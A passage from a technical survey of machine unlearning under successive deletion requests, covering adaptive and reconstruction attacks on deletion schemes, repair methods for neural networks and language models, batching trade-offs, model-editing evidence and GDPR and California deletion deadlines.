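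Some such record of the data may be necessary. If a model stores only an average, the datasets {4, 6} and {4, 5, 6} produce the same model, 5. Deleting the 4 should give 6 in the first case and 5.5 in the second, and no method given only the model and the deleted record can get both right. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) uses this kind of ambiguity to prove limits for several standard learning algorithms. It concludes that models designed for such deletion may have to retain more information than ordinarily trained models do.

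An attacker can also steal stored information. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025) proposes a weaker guarantee that protects only against an attacker who can obtain what the system has stored. Under this guarantee, a system that stores less data can be both safer and faster to update.

### When choices depend on the data or the model

Operators often choose settings such as λ by cross-validation, training a model with each candidate value on part of the data and keeping the value whose model best predicts the rest. The deleted record may have influenced that choice, and a Newton step leaves the chosen settings unchanged.

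Suriyakumar and Wilson give an example in which the model is a single number, an estimate of an average. Nine of the ten records are −0.1 and one is 10. Cross-validation chooses between no penalty and an infinite penalty, which forces the estimate to zero. Because of the outlier, it picks the infinite penalty. If the outlier's owner then deletes it, a new cross-validation would pick no penalty and the estimate would be −0.1, but the unlearned model stays at zero. With n records, this gap is 1/n, while the noise is proportional to 1/n² and too small to hide it.

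Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* that someone may request deletion because of what a published model reveals about them. Such requests can violate the assumption in many proofs that requests are independent of the random choices made in training, such as which record went into which shard.

Their example uses three shards and a dataset that contains every record twice. Each sub-model is a lookup table that contains only the records in its own shard, and the ensemble takes a majority vote. It labels a record correctly if the two copies are in different shards, which happens about two thirds of the time. If the owners of all the correctly labelled records then delete them, only pairs within a single shard remain, and the ensemble labels all of them wrong. Full retraining would shuffle the records again and get about two thirds right. The SISA-style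 model is therefore easy to distinguish from a retrained one, although the method is exact when requests don't depend on the model.

The team also attacked SISA on three image collections, with the sub-models public. They guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose sub-model was most confident about its label, then deleted the images they had assigned to half of the shards. If the guarantee held, the retrained sub-models for those shards would be the less accurate group half the time. With SISA the proportion differed from half, so the guarantee had failed. Adding moderate noise during training stopped the attack with only a modest loss of accuracy.

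Gupta and colleagues prove that a guarantee for deletion requests made independently of the published outputs also covers requests that depend on them, if those outputs are differentially private with respect to the training program's random choices. Each answered query uses up some of that privacy, so the operator eventually has to retrain. Gupta and colleagues concede that the constants in their theorems are too large to be useful in most realistic settings.

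According to their analysis, methods that draw fresh randomness after each request are already safe, including the basic version of Descent-to-Delete and the Newton method of Sekhari and colleagues. They also list Guo and colleagues' method as safe, but it draws its random term during training and keeps it through later deletions. By their own criterion, its guarantee might not hold when requests depend on the model.

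### Retraining can expose the people who stay

All these guarantees treat retraining as the ideal, but even exact retraining can leak deleted data. If an operator publishes an exact sum before and after Ana's data is deleted, the difference is Ana's value. Adding fresh noise to every publication, as Descent-to-Delete does, limits this leak. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on people who never asked for deletion.

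Suppose five people contribute the values 3, 5, 8, 12 and 20, and the operator publishes the median, 8. If the person who contributed 20 leaves, the operator publishes the lower of the two middle values, 5, which reveals another person's data.

A median exposes one person's value even without deletions, so the team looked for a task that is safe until deletions begin. In one of their constructions, each record is a number from 1 to n, and the hidden data is a random half of those numbers. The attacker owns many extra copies of each number, and the number of copies is always a multiple of three. The task is to estimate how many numbers have a count that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Adding or removing one record changes the answer by at most one, so a little noise makes a single answer private.

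The attacker then picks a group of numbers and deletes two copies of each. A number in the group now leaves a remainder of 2 only if it is also in the hidden data, so the next answer approximates the number of hidden records in the group. Deleting one more copy of each resets the counts, and the attacker can pick another group. With enough answers, the attacker can reconstruct almost the entire hidden dataset, even if each answer contains some noise.

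This version needs a number of deletions proportional to n². Cohen and colleagues reduce the number of records the attacker must own by building the groups into the task itself, so that this number can grow arbitrarily slowly with the dataset. Any algorithm that reproduces perfect retraining on their final task is vulnerable, so a definition of unlearning that perfect retraining satisfies cannot by itself protect the remaining data. Because they designed the task for the proof, the result doesn't show that ordinary classifiers leak this much.

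One proposed definition requires that an attacker who requests deletions learn nothing about the remaining records beyond what the initial model and the deleted values reveal. Exact sums meet this definition, as do some existing unlearning algorithms.

The reconstruction depends on seeing a new output after each round of deletions. An operator who published only one updated model after many requests would give the attacker far fewer outputs to combine, although in the median example a single update is enough.

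## Can one-at-a-time unlearning be repaired?

Publishing updates less often makes people wait longer for their data to be deleted, and the GDPR normally gives an organisation one month to act. The best argument for keeping sequential unlearning is that handling requests one at a time does not by itself harm a model. Some simple models can unlearn thousands of records in a row and end up identical to models retrained without those records. Neural networks can't do this, but most of the collapses described so far came from methods designed for a single request. Several teams have since added protection against later requests. In the longest test so far, one such method kept most of a language model's abilities through 300 deletions.

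### Models that delete a record exactly

Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each feature of a record by a weight and adding up the results. Training finds the weights w with the smallest squared error. If X is the table of training records, one per row, and y is the list of correct answers, those weights are

w = A⁻¹Xᵀy, with A = XᵀX.

Deleting a record with features x and correct answer a means subtracting xxᵀ from A. Mathematicians call this a rank-one change, because every row of xxᵀ is a multiple of the same row. For such changes, the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse without a fresh inversion:

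(A − xxᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ + A⁻¹xxᵀA⁻¹ / (1 − h), with h = xᵀA⁻¹x.

The new weights follow directly:

w_new = w − A⁻¹x(a − xᵀw) / (1 − h).

The term a − xᵀw is the model's error on the deleted record, and h, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the record pulled the fit towards itself. (If h is exactly 1, the remaining data cannot determine all the weights and the formula fails.)

Suppose three records have one feature each, with features and answers (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6). Then A is 14 and w is 23/14, or about 1.64. For the third record, the model predicts 4.93, so its error is 1.07, and h is 9/14. The formula subtracts about 0.64 from w and leaves exactly 1, the same weight as training on the first two records alone.

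With 1,000 features, the update takes roughly a million operations, whereas a new inversion takes about a billion. The next deletion starts from the correct retrained model, so only small rounding errors accumulate in the stored inverse, and the operator can clear them by occasionally recomputing the inverse.

Decision forests need a special design. A decision tree sorts records by asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant's income exceeds a certain amount, and a forest combines the answers of many trees. Training normally picks the question that best separates the records at each branching point. Deleting one record can change which question is best, and the program must then rebuild everything below that point. Jonathan Brophy and Daniel Lowd reduced this work in *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests* (2021). Their method chooses the top questions at random, so a deletion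 rarely affects them. Further down, the program stores the counts it used to score the candidate questions. It subtracts the deleted record from these counts and rebuilds a branch only if a different question now scores best. The result has the same distribution as retraining, but the method needs extra storage and the questions at the top are somewhat less informative.

In both cases, the operator keeps a summary of the data and can subtract one record from it. Nobody has found an equivalent for a neural network's weights, so the repairs for networks limit the damage instead.

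### Limiting how far the weights move

Lee and colleagues, who traced the collapse of image generators to parameter drift, tested three ways to limit that drift. An operator can add any of them to an existing unlearning method.

A penalty on large updates adds λ‖w − w_prev‖ᵖ to the unlearning loss, where w_prev is the model's weights after the previous request. With p = 1, the penalty favours changing few weights, and with p = 2 it favours small changes to many. Because the penalty measures distance only from the previous model, small changes can still add up over successive requests.

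Selective fine-tuning changes only the weights that matter most for the current request. The program multiplies each weight by its gradient, ranks the weights by the size of the result and updates only the top few per cent.

Merging removes each concept separately from the original model, then keeps only the largest weight changes from each resulting model and averages them. A new request needs only one new removal and a new merge, but the operator has to store the changes from all earlier removals.

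All three reduced drift and preserved more of what the model could draw, and merging did best overall. Each still protected unrelated concepts better than related ones, as George and colleagues also found with their distance penalty. Merging can also bring a deleted concept back, because averaging shrinks each change to the weights, which can leave them short of the threshold at which the concept disappears.

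Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning for Streaming Forgetting*, also return to the original weights every time. Their method, SAFE, computes each new model with a single gradient step from there. Before the first request, the program calculates the average gradient over all the training data, which it then no longer needs. When the forget set F_t arrives, it corrects the stored average:

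g_t = (N_{t−1}/N_t) g_{t−1} − (1/N_t) × Σ ∇ℓ(z, w₀), summed over every record z in F_t,

where N_t is the number of records left and w₀ the original weights. If a model has 1,000 records and an average gradient of zero, deleting a record with gradient 2 gives −2/999. Deleting another with gradient 1 gives −3/998, and the order of the two deletions makes no difference. The operator therefore gets the clean start of simultaneous unlearning without recomputing the gradients for earlier deletions. A second part of the update moves the model's predictions on deleted data towards those of a retrained model. Since no retrained model exists, SAFE has to estimate what it would predict.

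Shen and colleagues prove that the total error over T requests grows no faster than √T + V_T, where V_T is the total change in the ideal retrained model over those requests. Unlike the guarantees for logistic regression, this bound does not require a convex loss. But if every request changes the ideal model by a similar amount, V_T grows in proportion to T, and the bound allows the average error per request to stay constant. A single step also relies on gradients measured at the original weights, which probably become less reliable as deletions accumulate.

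### Steering around related concepts

Limiting distance does little for related concepts, whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words in the generator) are close to that of the removed concept. Lee and colleagues therefore restrict the direction of each update. A language model first suggests concepts related to the one being removed, and the program keeps those whose embeddings are close to it. If C is a table with these embeddings as its columns, the program replaces the gradient g with

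g′ = (I − P)g, where P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ.

P extracts the part of g that lies along the related concepts, and subtracting that part from g leaves only the component at right angles to all of them.

Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions, and the operator wants to remove "bear", with embedding (1, 0), and keep "cat", with embedding (0.8, 0.6). The generator uses a word's key to look up the concept. Multiplying one row of a weight table by the word's embedding gives one number in that key. For "bear", the gradient of this number with respect to the row points along (1, 0). A step of size 0.1 against the gradient lowers the number by 0.1 for "bear", but also by 0.08 for "cat".

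The projection subtracts the part of the gradient that lies along "cat":

(1, 0) − 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, −0.48).

For "cat", the same step now changes the number by 0.1 × (0.8 × 0.36 − 0.6 × 0.48), which is zero. For "bear", it still lowers the number, but only by 0.036, so the program needs nearly three times as many steps. If the similarity between the two words were 0.95 instead of 0.8, about a tenth of the original effect would remain. In two dimensions, if a second related concept pointed in any other direction, no step could leave both protected concepts unchanged. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so a step has far more possible directions, but each additional protected concept can rule some out.

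Projection preserved related concepts better than the other repairs, whether the model unlearned styles or objects. For objects, it was slightly worse than merging and selective fine-tuning at preserving unrelated concepts. Combining it with the other repairs helped further, and Lee and colleagues recommend projection with selective fine-tuning as a starting point. However, when SDXL, another image generator, unlearned six celebrities, merging did better than projection, and the two together did best.

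With projection, the total number of training steps grew almost in proportion to the number of requests, while it grew faster with simultaneous unlearning. So projection avoids much of the damage from sequential unlearning while keeping its main saving in computation.

### Protecting earlier deletions

Belieni and colleagues propose Continual Orthogonal Projection (COP), which applies similar geometry to language models but protects earlier deletions instead of related knowledge. COP tries to prevent a new update from restoring some of the deleted information or from continuing to unlearn material that the model has already forgotten. The latter reduces the model's utility for no benefit.

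Each linear layer of the model multiplies an incoming list of numbers, x, by a table of weights. After a request, the program runs the forget set through the model once more and records the inputs to each layer. It compresses these inputs into a limited number of directions, at most 256 in the main tests, and adds them to a stored set V. For every later request, it replaces the layer's gradient G with

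G′ = G(I − VVᵀ).

If an earlier input x lies entirely within the stored directions, then G′x = 0 and the layer's output for x stays the same. The projection also applies to the gradient from the retain set, which might otherwise help the model relearn deleted facts.

The team added COP to four standard methods, all with a retain term, and removed ten fictional authors from Llama-3.2-3B in five requests. The last two columns give the share of words in the deleted answers that the model still predicts correctly given the preceding words.

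| | Utility without COP | Utility with COP | Deleted words predicted, without COP | Deleted words predicted, with COP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.224 | 0.566 | 12% | 71% |
| NPO | 0.456 | 0.571 | 52% | 56% |
| SimNPO | 0.554 | 0.600 | 66% | 71% |
| Training to answer "I don't know" | 0.056 | 0.477 | 55% | 67% |

The original model had a utility of 0.667 and predicted 99% of the words in the deleted answers. COP raised utility in every case, with large gains for the two methods that had collapsed, but the models also predicted more of the deleted answers. These percentages overstate how much the models remember, because grammar and context make many words easy to guess. However, adding COP to NPO also increased the overlap between the model's own answers and the deleted ones, from 0.21 to 0.33. On the smaller 1B model, NPO with COP had higher utility and predicted fewer deleted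 words than NPO alone, so better retention does not always mean weaker forgetting.

Belieni and colleagues prove that COP leaves the model's output on a deleted example exactly unchanged, however many requests follow, if three conditions hold. The projection must apply to the final weight change, every trainable weight must belong to a projected linear layer, and every layer's input for that example must lie within the stored directions. The protection was only approximate in their experiments, which violated all three conditions. The optimiser altered the updates after projection, some trainable weights had no projection, and compression discarded some directions.

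COP also has a limited capacity, because the stored directions are no longer available to later requests. Most layers in the 3B model take 3,072 inputs, so if every request adds 256 directions, 12 requests will use up all the directions and those layers can no longer change. The experiments tested only five requests. A lower limit per request would leave room for more requests, but utility was lower with smaller limits.

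Storing V takes less space than keeping full gradients, but the amount is not negligible. After five requests, V can hold 1,280 directions of 3,072 numbers each, about two fifths as many numbers as a 3,072-by-3,072 layer. V is also derived from the deleted data, and the team did not test whether an attacker could extract any of that data from it.

### Two earlier attempts for language models

ALKN, a method Wuerkaixi and colleagues designed for sequences of unlearning requests, first trains a copy of the current model further on the forget set, which strengthens the unwanted knowledge. It then measures how much each weight changed and subtracts 80% of that change from the current model. Training the copy lowers a loss that cannot fall below zero, so the process can't diverge as gradient ascent can.

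ALKN limits the damage with three additions. It trains the copy less forcefully on text that the model has already partly forgotten. It gradually narrows the update from all the weights to 30% of them, favouring those that earlier requests did not change. It also uses a lower learning rate for weights that earlier requests did change. Without the first addition, utility on Phi-1.5 after five requests was 0.335 instead of 0.453.

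In a harder test, Llama-2-7B unlearned the text of three Harry Potter books in turn. NPO with a retain term reduced the model's score for completing general text from 0.76 to zero. ALKN reduced it only to 0.56, a loss of about a quarter. ALKN also has to store a gradient for the retain set that is as large as the model. Xu and colleagues measured 141 gigabytes of graphics memory for ALKN on a seven-billion-parameter model, compared with 82 for gradient ascent.

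O³, from *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* by Chongyang Gao and colleagues (2025), freezes the original weights and trains one small adapter for all requests. A penalty discourages new deletions from changing the adapter in the same directions as earlier ones. A detector estimates how closely each question resembles the deleted data, which determines how strongly the adapter affects the answer. O³ needs only 22 gigabytes in the same comparison and leaves most ordinary questions to the original model. But the deleted information remains in the frozen weights, and the original model answers any question about it that the detector misses.

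### FIT and 300 single-record requests

FIT, from Xu and colleagues, adapts the procedure to each request:

1. It splits the text into short chunks and compares them with those from earlier requests. If a chunk is very similar to an earlier one, FIT checks how much the model's loss on the request changes without it. If the change is small, FIT skips the chunk as redundant.
2. It measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the numerical representation of the text. For the least sensitive requests it uses an aggressive method, training on random labels. For the middle group it uses NPO, and for the most sensitive it uses NPO with a penalty for changed predictions on the retain set.
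3. It switches off each layer in turn, ranks the layers by how much this changes the loss, and updates only the top quarter.

The team tested FIT on five models with 6 to 14 billion parameters, using up to 300 deletion requests of one record each. The table gives forgetting first and utility second. As before, 1 means a match with a model trained only on the retained records, and 0.73 means a difference of 27% in either direction.

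| | Llama-3-8B, 60 requests | Llama-3-8B, 300 requests | Qwen3-14B, 60 requests | Qwen3-14B, 300 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.73 / 0.71 | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.89 / 0.78 |
| ALKN | 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.60 / 0.62 | 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.74 / 0.71 |
| O³ | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.64 / 0.63 | 0.87 / 0.91 | 0.86 / 0.75 |

FIT's advantage appears mainly in long sequences of requests. O³ was ahead of it on Llama-3-8B after 60 and 120 requests, and ALKN was ahead on Qwen3-14B after 120 and 180. Many of these gaps are no larger than the variation between runs, which was around 0.05. FIT did best on the chat version of Llama-2-7B, scoring 0.94 for forgetting and 0.98 for utility after 300 requests, and it also had the best overall results on Yi-6B after 300. On the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, other methods were sometimes ahead at intermediate stages.

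The models mostly retained their general abilities. After 300 deletions, Llama-3-8B scored 65.6% on the general-knowledge test MMLU and 57.0% on the mathematics test GSM8K, compared with 66.0% and 58.8% for the reference model. Qwen3-14B's mathematics score was further below its reference, at 74.3% compared with 84.8%.

Removing the choice of layers did less harm than removing the choice of method, but utility on Llama-3-8B still fell to 0.48 after 300 requests.

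FIT needs about 42 gigabytes of graphics memory on the seven-billion-parameter model, half as much as gradient ascent, because it updates fewer layers. Ranking the layers takes extra computation because it requires running the model once per layer. FIT also has to keep a record of earlier requests for comparison, which is awkward if the operator has promised to erase them. And it never unlearns the chunks it skips. GPT-4o gave these chunks a low average sensitivity, between 1.5 and 2 on a five-point scale, but skipping them means that a request to remove the whole text is only partly fulfilled.

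### Why the comparisons disagree

Belieni and colleagues report that neither O³ nor ALKN preserves both forgetting and utility as requests accumulate. After five requests to forget invented authors, O³ had kept Llama-3.2-3B's utility at 0.639, but the model still predicted 91% of the words in the deleted answers. With ALKN, utility had fallen to 0.040. When the requests concerned real people, the model forgot well with O³, but its utility fell from 0.497 to 0.062. With ALKN, its utility was 0.156 and it retained much of what it should have forgotten.

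These results are much worse than those Xu and colleagues found for the same two methods after 60 times as many requests, although each of those requests was much smaller. The settings may explain part of the difference. In the test with real people, O³ used detector settings meant for the invented authors and, unlike COP, had no retain data. Belieni and colleagues tried 12 combinations of settings for ALKN, so one careless choice is unlikely to explain its collapse, but the method may need different tuning for each model.

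Each team found its own method best overall, and nobody has yet compared COP with FIT. Their results show that the repairs reduce the damage from a sequence of requests. But neither team reports results for removing all the data in a single run, so it is unclear whether the repairs eliminate the extra damage from handling requests one at a time.

### Rules instead of new weights

An operator can avoid cumulative damage to the weights by not changing them. *ICCU*, by Pan and Wang, turns deletion requests into written rules for refusing questions. The program groups the records in a request by topic and has a language model summarise each group in one rule. It stores the rule with the group's average embedding and discards the records. When a user asks a question, the program compares it with the stored averages. If the question is far from all of them, the model answers normally. If it is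 close, a language model checks whether any of the nearest rules applies.

Adding a rule doesn't change the existing ones, so the order of requests doesn't matter, and the operator can reverse a deletion by removing its rule. Checking a question separately requires a second call to the language model. Alternatively, the operator can put the rules in the model's instructions and have it produce the decision and a possible answer together, which needs one call but a longer prompt.

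Pan and Wang tested the separate check on three successive requests to block hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. With Qwen3-14B, ICCU refused 94% to 96% of the dangerous questions and 3.3% of the MMLU questions, which it should have answered. A simpler filter, which used a language model to check whether each question belonged to the forbidden field, refused 47% to 76% of the dangerous questions and 28% of the MMLU questions.

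Refusing to answer may be all the operator wants for hazardous knowledge, provided that users can reach the model only through the operator's service. It is a weak response to a request for erasure, because the information stays in the weights, as it does with CURaTE's filter. Users can also infer from a refusal that the topic is on a list, whereas a model that had never seen the data would lack the answer. Finally, a rule for refusing questions about Ana has to describe her in enough detail to recognise those questions, so the operator must keep some information about her for as long as the rule is in use.

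## What is gained by waiting and deleting in batches?

An operator that decides to change the weights can wait until several requests have arrived and handle them together. Waiting means the model goes through fewer updates, and it can make starting each update from the original weights more practical. Starting from the original weights is still a separate choice. If the operator collects three requests and then continues from the last unlearned model, the new model keeps whatever damage that one already had.

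### Twelve requests

Suppose the operator of an image generator receives 12 requests, each to remove one concept, and the work in each run is proportional to the number of concepts removed.

| Procedure | Runs | Concepts processed in all | Updates between the original and the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request at a time, from the previous model | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| A restart from the original weights after every request | 12 | 1 + 2 + ... + 12 = 78 | 1 |
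| Rounds of three, from the previous model | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Rounds of three, from the original weights | 4 | 3 + 6 + 9 + 12 = 30 | 1 |
| One run at the end | 1 | 12 | 1 |

Under this assumption, waiting saves no computation compared with plain sequential unlearning, which already processes each concept only once. Compared with restarting after every request, rounds of three cut the number of concepts processed from 78 to 30. With n requests in rounds of b, the restarts process n(n/b + 1)/2 concepts. Larger rounds reduce this total, but it still grows with the square of n, so 120 requests in rounds of three would require processing 2,460 concepts.

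Lee and colleagues plot the growth in training steps but give no running times. Their step counts for Concept Ablation still allow a rough check of the assumption. Removing one to six concepts from the original weights took between 175 and 350 steps per concept, with no steady trend. All six restarts together took 5,600 steps, 2.7 times as many as the sequential runs, compared with a predicted 3.5 times. Two rounds of three concepts would have taken 800 + 2,100 = 2,900 steps, 1.4 times the sequential total, compared with a predicted 1.5. The assumption is therefore reasonable for short series, though it somewhat overstates how many extra steps restarting takes. The run with six concepts needed the most steps per concept, so restarting could take even more extra steps in longer series.

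Lee and colleagues' comparison of sequential and simultaneous unlearning is good evidence for starting fresh. They did not test rounds that continue from the previous model, so we can't tell from their work what fewer updates achieve alone.

### Deleting images in fewer rounds

The doctoral thesis *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* explicitly recommends waiting. It introduces a method called AMUN. For each image in the forget set, AMUN finds a slightly altered copy that the model mislabels, then trains the model further on that copy with that wrong label. This lowers the model's confidence on the original image and has little effect elsewhere.

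The thesis used AMUN and several other methods to remove 5,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, in five requests of 1,000. After each request, a membership inference attack, which guesses whether a model trained on a given image, measured whether the deleted images resembled retained images or new ones. Unlearning became less effective with each request, for one of two reasons:

- If the operator has the retained data, every run trains on it again, including images that a later request will delete. By the time those images are due for removal, the model is more confident about them than it was at the start.
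- If the operator no longer has the retained data, every run trains on only 1,000 images and their altered copies. The model's accuracy on everything else declines as the requests continue.

In the second situation, the thesis advises letting a certain number of requests accumulate, or at least training on a sample of the retained data if one is available. The first situation also shows why any operator with a queue should take records out of the retain set as soon as they are queued for deletion, so that no run in the meantime reinforces them.

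It is less clear how much waiting would have helped. In a separate test without access to the retained data, AMUN removed 5,000 images in a single run, leaving test accuracy at 91.7%, compared with 94.3% for a retrained model. The attack scored 52 on a scale where 50 means guessing. The thesis shows the results of the five-request series only in graphs. It also reused settings tuned for removing 10% of the data at once, although each request covered only 2%. Settings suited to small requests might have prevented some of the decline.

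Shen and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by deleting 16,000 images in 40 rounds of 400 and again in 20 rounds of 800. The table gives test accuracy, in per cent, for their method, SAFE, and for Descent-to-Delete. They applied Descent-to-Delete to neural networks, although its guarantees cover only convex losses.

| | SAFE, 40 rounds | SAFE, 20 rounds | Descent-to-Delete, 40 rounds | Descent-to-Delete, 20 rounds |
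|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9 | 98.7 | 98.8 | 98.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.8 | 89.4 | 89.6 | 89.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 85.4 | 69.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 43.5 | 35.4 | 20.0 | 20.1 |

Halving the number of rounds brought no consistent benefit. SAFE always returns to the original weights, so fewer rounds help it little. Its advantage with 40 rounds on Tiny-ImageNet may come from its step size, which shrinks as the planned number of rounds grows. The smaller steps preserved more of what the model had learned, including from the deleted images. With 40 rounds, it still labelled 47.5% of those images correctly, compared with 42.2% for a retrained model and 40.1% for SAFE with 20 rounds.

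Descent-to-Delete is the more relevant case, because it continues from the previous weights. Its result on CIFAR-10 with 20 rounds was poor but highly variable, with a standard deviation of 27 points. On the other three datasets, the number of rounds made almost no difference, which fits the theory behind the method, in which each run corrects part of the error left by earlier ones. Methods without such a correction probably have more to gain from waiting.

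Waiting also changes which method is worth using. *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (2026) reports a series of eight requests, each to delete 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. The faster of its two methods took 461 seconds in total, about 21 times faster than retraining after every request, which took 9,854 seconds. But an operator who waited for all eight requests and retrained once would need only about 1,140 seconds, if training time is proportional to the number of images. The approximate method is about two and a half times faster than that, but retraining is exact. The slower method, which first trains additional models to estimate how a retrained model would behave, had still taken longer than repeated retraining after eight requests.

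### Can a batch be too large?

Researchers disagree about whether it is harder to remove a large forget set from a language model all at once or in several rounds. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) notes that removing all the targets at once can be unstable and end in collapse. It describes an earlier alternative that splits the forget set into chunks and trains on retained data alongside each one. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* treats several rounds as the harder task because errors too small to matter in one round could build up. Its own method stayed close to retraining through all five rounds, so the experiment doesn't demonstrate the build-up.

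The AMUN thesis suggests that the gain from deleting in batches depends on the method. When the forget set grew from 10% to 50% of CIFAR-10, AMUN's average distance from a retrained model fell from 0.62 to 0.33 points with access to the retained data, but rose from 1.94 to 2.51 without it. With another method, which trains the model on wrong labels, test accuracy fell from 93% to 50% even with access to the retained data.

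More evidence comes from model editing, which changes individual facts in a language model, such as who is prime minister. Several editing methods treat one layer's table of weights, W, as a lookup table. A list of numbers representing the subject, called a key, goes in, and a list representing the fact, called a value, comes out. MEMIT, a widely used method, changes many facts at once by adding

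Δ = (V − WK)Kᵀ(λC₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

to W. The columns of K are the keys of the facts to change, and those of V are the new values. C₀ summarises the keys of facts that should stay the same, and λ sets how strongly the method protects them.

In *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024) used MEMIT and the closely related method EMMET to make 4,096 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of different sizes, from single edits to one batch of 4,096. The single large batch did worst on most measures, and four batches of 1,024 did best, but larger batches disturbed neighbouring facts less. Yoon and colleagues concluded that sequential editing is an important part of editing at scale.

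The optimal batch size of 1,024 should be treated with some caution, because the team also tuned λ with batches of 1,024. In the tuning runs for MEMIT, raising λ tenfold from the chosen value lowered the combined score from 86 to 50, so other batch sizes might have done better with λ tuned for them. The result also comes from editing only one layer.

Later work has found that small batches can be much worse. *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) reports 2,000 edits to the same model in batches of 200, 100, 50 and 10. MEMIT deteriorated as the batches shrank, most of all at 10. When edits are made in sequence, a later one can partly undo an earlier one. For example, suppose one row of W starts at (0, 0), and we want the key (1, 0) to return 1 and the key (0.6, 0.8) to return 0. The smallest change that makes the first edit gives the row (1, 0), which returns 0.6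 for the second key. The smallest change that corrects the second key gives (0.64, −0.48), but the first key then returns 0.64 instead of 1. A joint edit solves for both keys together and gives (1, −0.75), which returns both correct values.

Whether larger batches help also depends on the method. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), MEMIT performed best with all the edits in one batch and got sharply worse as batches shrank. FT-M, which trains the model further on the new facts, did best with one edit at a time and got drastically worse as batches grew. The paper suggests that this is because FT-M minimises the total error over a batch, which can leave individual facts wrong, while MEMIT works out the change for each fact before combining them. When MEMIT edited Llama-3-8B in batches of 20, the model gradually lost earlier edits and new edits became less effective. Shi and colleagues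 found the same two failures in image classifiers that unlearned one set of data after another.

The MEMIT results would be consistent with each other if larger batches help up to a certain size and then do harm, but nobody has established that size. Two studies from 2026 found problems with both large and small batches. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) tested single batches of 500 to 10,000 edits and sequences of 100 to 5,000 individual edits. Existing methods generally got worse as the batch grew, and several also lost much of their performance after 5,000 edits in sequence. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, held the total at 10,000 edits and used batches of 1, 20 and 200. The existing methods collapsed or deteriorated severely in at least one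 setting. A new method, which keeps edits away from the directions that carry most of the model's existing knowledge, worked well at all three sizes.

Editing is only indirect evidence about deletion, because an editor has a correct new answer to aim for, which an unlearning method usually lacks. But an operator can decide how long to wait without knowing the best batch size, because it can split the accumulated requests into smaller batches, as with certified Newton steps.

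### How long may a request wait?

The GDPR requires an organisation to erase personal data "without undue delay" once a valid ground for erasure applies. The organisation must also tell the person what it has done, again without undue delay and within one month at the latest. It can extend this by two months if the complexity and number of requests make that necessary, but it must explain the delay within the first month. A regulator might be more willing to accept a delay that a long training run makes unavoidable than one that only saves money, but the regulation doesn't mention training runs.

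California already handles some deletion requests in batches. Its Delete Act of 2023 created an online platform where a resident can send one deletion request to every registered data broker (a company that sells personal information about people with whom it has no direct relationship). Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to collect requests at least once every 45 days and delete the data within 45 days of receiving a request, so a request that just misses one collection could take about 90 days. Brokers must also keep deleting new information they acquire about the same people. The Act covers only data brokers. Under California's general privacy law, other businesses have 45 days to respond to a deletion request and can extend this once by another 45.

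These deadlines clearly apply to databases, but whether they apply to trained weights is unsettled. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that a large language model does not store personal data. On that view, a person could demand that training records be erased and a system's outputs changed, but could not make demands about the weights. The European Data Protection Board, however, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if people are very unlikely to be able to extract that data from it, which authorities must judge case by case. California amended its privacy law in 2024 to state that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it.

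None of these texts sets a standard for how thoroughly a model must forget. If weights can contain personal data, it is unclear whether an approximate method satisfies the duty to erase, or how an operator would prove compliance. An operator who wants to be safe can also apply the database deadline to the weights. One who relies on Hamburg's reading could leave the weights unchanged until the next scheduled retraining.

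### Blocking answers, and requests that can't wait

While a deletion request is in the queue, the operator can stop the model from revealing the data. Pan and Wang's written refusal rules suit this because they are easy to add and remove. The operator could add a rule when the request arrives, unlearn the data in the next round, check that the model no longer reveals it, and then remove the rule. Pan and Wang did not test this sequence. Their rules also missed a few per cent of the questions they were meant to block, so the model would still answer some of those questions during the wait.

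Blocking doesn't help once a developer has published the model's weights. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) describes how a single batch before publication can then leave someone without a remedy. In one example, a company lets people query a model and request deletion before it releases the weights. Bob sees that the model doesn't reveal his data, so he makes no request. The company then unlearns everyone else's data in one batch and publishes the resulting model, which does reveal Bob's data. In another example, a company updates its model after every request. After several updates, Alice notices that the model has begun to repeat her data, and she can still ask the company to remove it.

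Frequent updates can also help people who want to damage a model. Cianfarani and Cohen prove that, in a simple learning problem, these attackers can do more harm if they see each new version before choosing the next deletion. Deleting in batches removes this advantage and also limits attacks that reconstruct remaining records from successive outputs.

Some deletion requests are too urgent to wait for a batch. Lubitzsch and colleagues argue that a recommender system should ideally act within seconds when a security team removes spam accounts, because fake clicks keep distorting recommendations until it does. Some legal deadlines are also much shorter than a month. The US Take It Down Act gives online platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images published without consent. The Act covers the published images, not the weights of a model trained on them, but an operator could hardly justify leaving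 such a model unblocked for a month.

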